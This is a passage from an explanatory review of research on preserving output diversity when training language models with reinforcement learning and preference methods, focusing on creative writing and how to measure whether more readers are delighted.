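| Method | MuSiQue, best of 30 | MuSiQue, diversity | Maze, best of 30 | Maze, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.423 | 0.634 | 0.714 | 0.905 |
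| GRPO | 0.728 | 0.054 | 0.432 | 0.003 |
| Random weights, one answer at a time | 0.728 | 0.061 | 0.432 | 0.090 |
| Best-of-k training on one score | 0.802 | 0.175 | 0.577 | 0.671 |
| VPO | 0.832 | 0.587 | 0.593 | 1.006 |

Randomizing the weights without a set did little, as the theory predicts. Best-of-k training on a single score kept more variety than GRPO, even though a single answer is optimal under best-of-k, so training can leave useful variety even when the objective doesn't guarantee it. VPO kept the most variety. On the mazes, the untrained model's best of 30 answers beat every trained model's, including VPO's, which suggests that VPO reduced the damage from training but didn't fully prevent it.

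VPO didn't help when the components of the reward ranked answers similarly. On chat data scored for five attributes, the rankings were so similar that the attributes amounted to one score, and VPO matched or did worse than the ordinary methods. A story generator trained on scores for plot, style and originality might therefore gain little if one general impression of quality determined all three. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also acknowledge that VPO lowers pass@1 somewhat in exchange for higher pass@k.

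### The dispute over rewarding variety directly

A simpler approach is to add a bonus for variety, such as the policy's entropy, to the ordinary objective. GX-Chen and colleagues object that an entropy bonus also rewards writing bad texts. Suppose good stories score 1 and bad ones score 0. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, always writing the same good story scores 1. Choosing between that story and a bad one with equal probability scores 0.5 for quality plus 0.69 for entropy, or 1.19. A small enough weight makes the first policy score higher but gives less protection against collapse.

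Other methods multiply a text's score by its average difference from the other drafts. In the example, the best policy is then an even mix of the two good stories, as it should be, but the objective ranks other policies strangely. A policy that writes one good story and the bad story equally often scores 0.25, but one that writes the good story 99% of the time and the bad one 1% of the time scores about 0.01. Training could therefore make the texts worse on the way to a better mix. Adding the diversity score instead of multiplying by it reduces this distortion, but the result depends heavily on the weight given to diversity.

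Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar agree that an entropy bonus alone is not enough, because it ignores what the texts contain. They add a penalty for giving high probability to texts that resemble each other, Σ k(y, y′)π(y)π(y′), where k measures similarity. They prove that, for a suitable k, the combined objective has a unique optimum that gives every text some probability, and that an idealized form of training reaches it. They also suggest applying the penalty only to correct solutions, which partly addresses the complaint about rewarding bad texts. The developer still has to choose the similarity measure and the weights.

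A diversity bonus, which researchers have also used to train story generators, requires a measure of how texts differ and may reward differences that no reader cares about. ROSA instead requires information about how readers differ. If everyone has the same favorite story, ROSA produces that story every time, even for a subscriber who asks for a new one every week. A similarity penalty suits that subscriber better, unless each reader's rating accounts for what that person has already read.

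### Which readers love which stories?

A set objective depends on which readers like each text, and a reward model that predicts a separate distribution of ratings for each text doesn't capture this. For example, a ghost story and a comedy might each delight half of readers. Offering both delights everyone if they appeal to opposite halves, but only 50% of readers if they appeal to the same half. Each story's rating distribution is the same in both cases.

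Stories B and C have the same ambiguity. At a threshold of 9, B delights five of the ten readers and C delights two. We assumed earlier that C's two fans dislike B, so together the stories delight seven readers. If C's fans were among B's five, the pair would delight only five.

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) calls the missing information persistent annotator identity. Its example is an agent that passes through a sequence of states, which two groups of people value differently. A model that stores a separate distribution for each state can fail to distinguish a route that is fair to both groups from one that is not. According to the paper, separate distributions are enough for a language model's single response, because the risk of that response depends only on its own ratings. A set of drafts is more like a route,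 because its value depends on whether the same reader likes several of the drafts.

Ignoring reader identity could even lead a policy to repeat itself. Suppose a developer estimates the set objective by drawing a new rating for each draft from its predicted distribution, as if a different person read each one. Two copies of the ghost story would then appear to delight 75% of readers, the same as an even mix of ghost story and comedy. But a reader who dislikes the first copy will also dislike the second.

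A developer who wants to use a set objective should therefore have the same readers rate several texts for each prompt and record who gave each rating. A reward model could then predict one reader's ratings for all the drafts at once, and each reader's predicted ratings would serve as one of ROSA's reward functions.

The 2024 paper offers Pareto Optimal Preference Learning as an alternative for comparisons without reader labels. The method starts with many random reward functions and goes through the recorded preferences in random order, keeping only the functions that agree with each one. If none of the remaining functions agrees with a preference, it keeps them all and moves on. Repeating this with new orders selects functions that satisfy different combinations of preferences, and small random changes to these functions provide candidates for the next round. When two preferences conflict,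 the earlier one determines which functions the method keeps, so different orders can preserve different tastes.

The researchers tested the method on simulated navigation, robot control and detecting harmful chatbot replies. They prove that if the preferences contain no noise, the best policy for each group is among those the method looks for. With real readers, a few careless choices could look like an additional group. The method also doesn't guarantee that the selected functions appear in proportion to the number of readers who share each taste, and ROSA needs those proportions to set how often it writes each group's favorite.

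## What have experiments on creative writing found?

A search for 2025 and 2026 experiments on writing, poetry and humor found none that trained a model on an upper quantile of human readers' ratings, a variance-adjusted score across readers or the probability of delighting a reader. Researchers have mostly trained writing models on a single quality score, sometimes with a second reward. For example, *RLMR* (2025) combines a reward for writing quality with one for following the prompt's constraints. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a story-writing model with a reward model that writes out its reasoning, and notes that people who judge creative writing often disagree.

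### Training on a predicted laugh

Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, came closest to a delight probability by training a chatbot partly on how likely an audience was to laugh. The chatbot, a version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters, talks to a partner model about an office task such as sorting a supply closet. The partner sometimes jokes, teases or complains. After each of the chatbot's replies, a third model continues the conversation, and the humor score depends on the probability p that this continuation begins with laughter:

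humor score = 1 + (log p)/18.4, or 0 if this is negative

On this scale, raising p from one in a million to two in a million adds as much as raising it from 30% to 60%. A delight probability would rise by 30 percentage points in the second case and hardly at all in the first.

In the last of three training runs, humor had 60% of the weight in the reward, and the rest rewarded staying on topic and avoiding repetition. Over 1,000 test conversations, a combined evaluation score rose from 0.652 to 0.742. About two thirds of that gain came from having fewer conversations scoring zero. The humor score alone rose by 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. Two repeats gave gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086.

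An increase of 0.0092 multiplies a typical laughter probability by about 1.18. In the first run, the typical probability was less than one in a million both before and after training, so a gain of that size would add very few laughs. No person rated the jokes, and the probability may not match the share of people who would laugh, as with other model judges.

### Learning more from unusual favorites

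Other experiments have tried to make stories more varied without lowering their average quality. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, used stories and upvotes from r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum behind LitBench. They paired stories written for the same prompt and trained with DPO, which normally gives every pair equal weight. Their version multiplies each pair's loss by δ, the deviation of the preferred story:

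loss = −δ · log σ(κ log[π(y_c|x)/π₀(y_c|x)] − κ log[π(y_r|x)/π₀(y_r|x)])

Here y_c is the preferred story and y_r the rejected one. The loss falls as the probability of y_c rises relative to that of y_r, compared with the starting policy. Deviation is a story's average distance from the other stories for its prompt. To measure distance, the researchers converted each story into two embeddings, one for meaning and one for style. Embeddings are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts.

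They rescaled the deviations for each prompt so that the lowest is 0 and the average is 1. With a linear rescaling, four stories with average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would get weights of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The policy would then learn nothing from pairs in which the most typical story is preferred.

These weights depend on differences between texts, not between readers, and they don't change which story in a pair is treated as the better one. If a minority of readers love a story but it gets fewer upvotes than the other story in its pair, it is still the rejected one, however original it is.

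Chung and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then sampled four stories for each of 1,000 test prompts. A reward model fitted to upvotes scored quality. The best Llama version scored almost as high as the strongest chatbots they tested, and its variety in meaning was close to that of the human stories. Five of the coauthors also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them, with three people voting on each comparison.

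| Chung and colleagues' method compared with | Has the best story | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

The quality lead over ordinary DPO was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that quality had fallen. Asking judges which set has the best story tests the upper tail of quality across outputs. It is a weaker test of the upper tail across readers, because the researchers took a majority vote among three colleagues. The judges also read summaries instead of full stories, and their agreement about quality was only fair.

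Some of the variety may come from stories drifting away from the prompt. For a prompt in which someone comforts a trembling new king, GPT-4o wrote four stories about self-doubt in a new ruler or manager. The new method's stories included one about a couple sheltering from a storm and one about a child who meets supernatural beings while diving. The one-sentence descriptions of these two stories don't mention a king, even a metaphorical one.

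The method needs several stories per prompt. When Chung and colleagues allowed at most four, quality dropped, probably because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Raising the lowest weights to 0.1 restored quality but reduced variety somewhat. They also report that pilot runs with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a separate reward model, did not work on this dataset. The risk-seeking policy gradients described earlier also need a separate reward model.

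Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change how training pairs are selected rather than how they are weighted. They choose a rare but good response from a pool for each prompt as the winner, and a common but poor one as the loser. They report that the resulting stories were 74.6% more diverse, with win rates similar to those of standard methods. In tests by Chung and colleagues with equal numbers of stories per prompt, this method usually produced less variety than deviation weighting but often scored slightly higher on quality.

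### Rewarding several parts of creativity

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend the same idea. They multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weighted sum of four scores for the preferred response:

- **Diversity:** its average distance in meaning from other preferred responses to the prompt.
- **Novelty:** how far the spread of meanings among its words departs from the average for those responses.
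- **Surprise:** how improbable the text is according to another language model.
- **Quality:** the score from an existing reward model.

None of these scores measures how strongly a reader reacts. The novelty score takes an absolute difference, so an unusually monotonous text can score as high as an unusually wide-ranging one. Improbable text can also be nonsense. Larson considered a different measure of surprise, but it accepted replies with shuffled words as readily as witty ones. When *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) trained poetry models to maximize originality, some outputs broke the required form or were ungrammatical. A KL penalty kept the outputs closer to the form.

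The dataset used for creative preference optimization could have supported a distributional reward model. It contains more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 creativity tests, and between two and 75 people rated each response. But Ismayilzada and colleagues removed raters whose scores seemed uninformative, combined the remaining ratings into one score and trained only on examples with full agreement. They acknowledge that this may hide real disagreement among raters.

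In one study, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 42,000 preference pairs. Each version did best on the score it was trained to raise, with little loss of quality. This is a weak test, because the researchers measured diversity, novelty and surprise with the same formulas they had used in training, and quality with a reward model fitted to the same preference data. On NoveltyBench, an independent benchmark, their models produced more novel responses than the comparison models, but a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the human responses, produced higher-quality ones.

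People also made 320 comparisons of overall creativity, and the version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat every baseline. The comparisons covered only four sentence-completion prompts, and each pairing of the five trained versions with the four baselines got about 16 judgments, too few for a precise win rate. The judges compared creativity, not enjoyment. The researchers also noticed that the trained models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic responses, even when the prompt did not ask for them.

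### Multiplying quality by difference

DARLING is a reinforcement learning method that rewards a response more if the policy's other responses to the prompt differ from it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier on human annotations to decide whether two responses say essentially the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses that the classifier labels as different from it. DARLING multiplies this share by a reward model's score and uses the product as the reward in GRPO.

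Suppose five of eight stories are equivalent and the other three are unique. Each of the five differs from three of the other seven stories, so its diversity is 3/7, while each unique story has a diversity of 1. If the reward is the score multiplied by diversity, an equivalent story scored 3 gets about 1.3, more than the 1 for a unique story scored 1. If the reward model had scored every story 10 points higher, the rewards would be about 5.6 and 11, and the unique story would get the larger one. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a developer who multiplies them has to choose one. GX-Chen and colleagues criticize multiplied rewards for a different reason, which is that they rank mixed policies in a strange order.

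Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight responses per prompt. The table shows a creative-writing rating from EQ-Bench and the number of distinct responses on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Training | Writing rating | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before this training | 636 | 5.28 |
| | GRPO | 659 | 2.08 |
| | DARLING | 905 | 5.49 |
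| Llama 3.3 70B | Before this training | 737 | 2.95 |
| | GRPO | 1261 | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 1531 | 4.26 |

Quality rose along with variety, and Li and colleagues think this is because the diversity reward made the policy explore more during training. But language models judged the quality, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet rating the writing, and its ratings may not match readers' preferences.

One published example also raises doubts about what the judges and the classifier reward. A user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says no explanation is needed. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. The DARLING version names three different shops across four answers, but explains every choice at length. Li and colleagues count the two answers that name the same shop as meaningfully different because they give different reasons.

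Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, score the variety of a set of texts with a determinantal point process, a formula based on how similar the texts are to one another. For two texts with similarity s between 0 and 1, the determinant is 1 − s², so two identical texts score zero. The score does not take readers' tastes into account.

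### Variety without a reward for variety

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, increased variety slightly without a diversity term in the objective. Their reward is the weighted share of checklist items that a response satisfies, as judged by a language model. After sampling eight responses to a prompt, they find up to five important items that the policy often misses, add these to the prompt as hints and sample eight more. If a hinted response beats the average of the unhinted ones on the full checklist, they train the policy to write it without the hints, giving extra weight to the parts it would rarely have written on its own. They stop using hints partway through training.

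On the benchmark CreativeWriting-V3, RISE-RL raised the average score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 40.3 to 46.7, while ordinary training on the same checklists raised it to 43.3. For the 14-billion-parameter model, RISE-RL raised the score from 64.9 to 71.0, while ordinary training left it unchanged. Language models graded both the quality and the variety of the writing.

Hou and colleagues report that RISE-RL scored 5.8% higher for diversity than the original 4-billion-parameter model. The score is based on a judge model's ratings, so the gain does not mean 5.8% more distinct stories. For each of 32 prompts, the judge compared sets of six stories from two versions of the model and gave a margin from −3 to +3, where 1 means that one set is slightly more diverse. The researchers converted an average margin m into a score of 1/2 + m/6. If the original model scored about 0.5,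 the gain was about 0.03, or 0.17 points on the margin scale.

The judge assessed diversity by differences in wording, structure, viewpoint, tone and imagery. It was told not to require different plots or themes, so six tellings of the same plot could count as highly diverse.

Hou and colleagues also publish a story by the 14-billion-parameter model about a day in a gladiator's life. The prompt ruled out combat scenes, but the story contains one and ends with a summary of itself. The judge still rated it the best of the four models' stories on 12 of 13 positive criteria, with a clear lead on following instructions. This is only one story, but it shows why a developer should check a judge's scores against human ratings.

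### Different words, different stories

None of these four methods measures variety by how differently readers react.

| Work | Quality compared with ordinary training | Who judged quality | Variety measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | About the same | Upvote model and five authors | Meaning and style |
| Ismayilzada and colleagues | Little or no loss | Models; people judged creativity | Meaning and improbability |
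| Li and colleagues | Higher | Models | Meaning and wording |
| Hou and colleagues | Higher | Models | Wording, structure and voice |

Conclusions about diversity can depend on how it is measured. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference training made vocabulary and syntax less varied in computer programs but more varied in creative writing. It also reports that post-trained models scored higher on effective semantic diversity than base models, which have had no instruction or preference training. This measure counts differences in meaning only among outputs of adequate quality, so varied but poor outputs do not raise a model's score.

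These measures can also miss a shared structure, since fifty stories could have different characters, settings and vocabulary but all move from grief to acceptance. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* classified stories by emotional arc and by type of opening. Both became less varied during post-training, even with methods designed to preserve diversity. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) used another measure, the distribution of genres, when it trained a Llama model on comparisons between groups of stories.

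Generated stories may resemble each other partly because of the preference data. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research that attributes the sameness to annotators' preference for familiar text, and other work that traces recurring names, settings and professions to preference data. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues pretraining on a varied collection of creative writing before any reinforcement learning, which therefore looks like a useful first step.

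### How to tell whether more readers are delighted

Greater variety among outputs doesn't show that more readers found something they loved. The new texts may be unusual but unappealing, or they may please only the people who already liked the old ones. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), people judged poetry contests between a base model and two models with instruction and preference training. The base model wrote the most original poems, but not always the ones people preferred or found pleasant.

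Suppose four models each write four stories for the same readers. Semantic distance here is the average difference in meaning between pairs of stories, measured with embeddings.

| The four stories | Top marks for an average story | Top mark for at least one | Dislike all four | Semantic distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one story | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Four horror plots with the same fans | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.6 |
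| Four genres with separate fans | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.6 |
| One plot in four voices with separate fans | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.1 |

The horror stories are far more varied than the four copies, yet they delight no additional readers and leave more readers with nothing they like. The four genres are just as varied as the horror stories but delight 80% of readers. The last row shows that a set can suit many tastes even when its stories differ little in meaning. As with ROSA, though, a reader who gets only one story may be worse off.

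Each column tests a different claim. In symbols, with t as the top mark and b as the highest mark that counts as dislike:

- **Share giving a top mark:** E over texts of P(u(y, z) = t). This should rise if training on the upper tail of readers' ratings works.
- **Share pleased by at least one of n texts:** P(maxᵢ u(yᵢ, z) = t). This should rise if a set objective works. If "pleased" means something less than a top mark, a lower threshold can replace t.
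- **Share who dislike all n:** P(maxᵢ u(yᵢ, z) ≤ b). This reveals whether a model is delighting some readers while offering others nothing.
- **Semantic distance:** the average of d(yᵢ, yⱼ) over pairs of texts. This shows whether the texts differ in meaning, without using readers' ratings.

The second and third measures require the same reader to rate all n texts. The readers should be people whose ratings were not used in training, and the developer should show them a random sample of the model's texts instead of its best ones. Randomly assigning readers to models would help keep one model from scoring higher just because its raters were more generous.

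The comparison model must also supply n texts, because giving readers more texts raises the share pleased by at least one through chance alone. If readers gave 5% of texts a top mark at random, about 19% of readers would appear to love at least one of four. A study would need about 350 readers per model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in this share from 30% to 40%. If each of them read four 20-minute stories, the two groups would spend about 930 hours reading.
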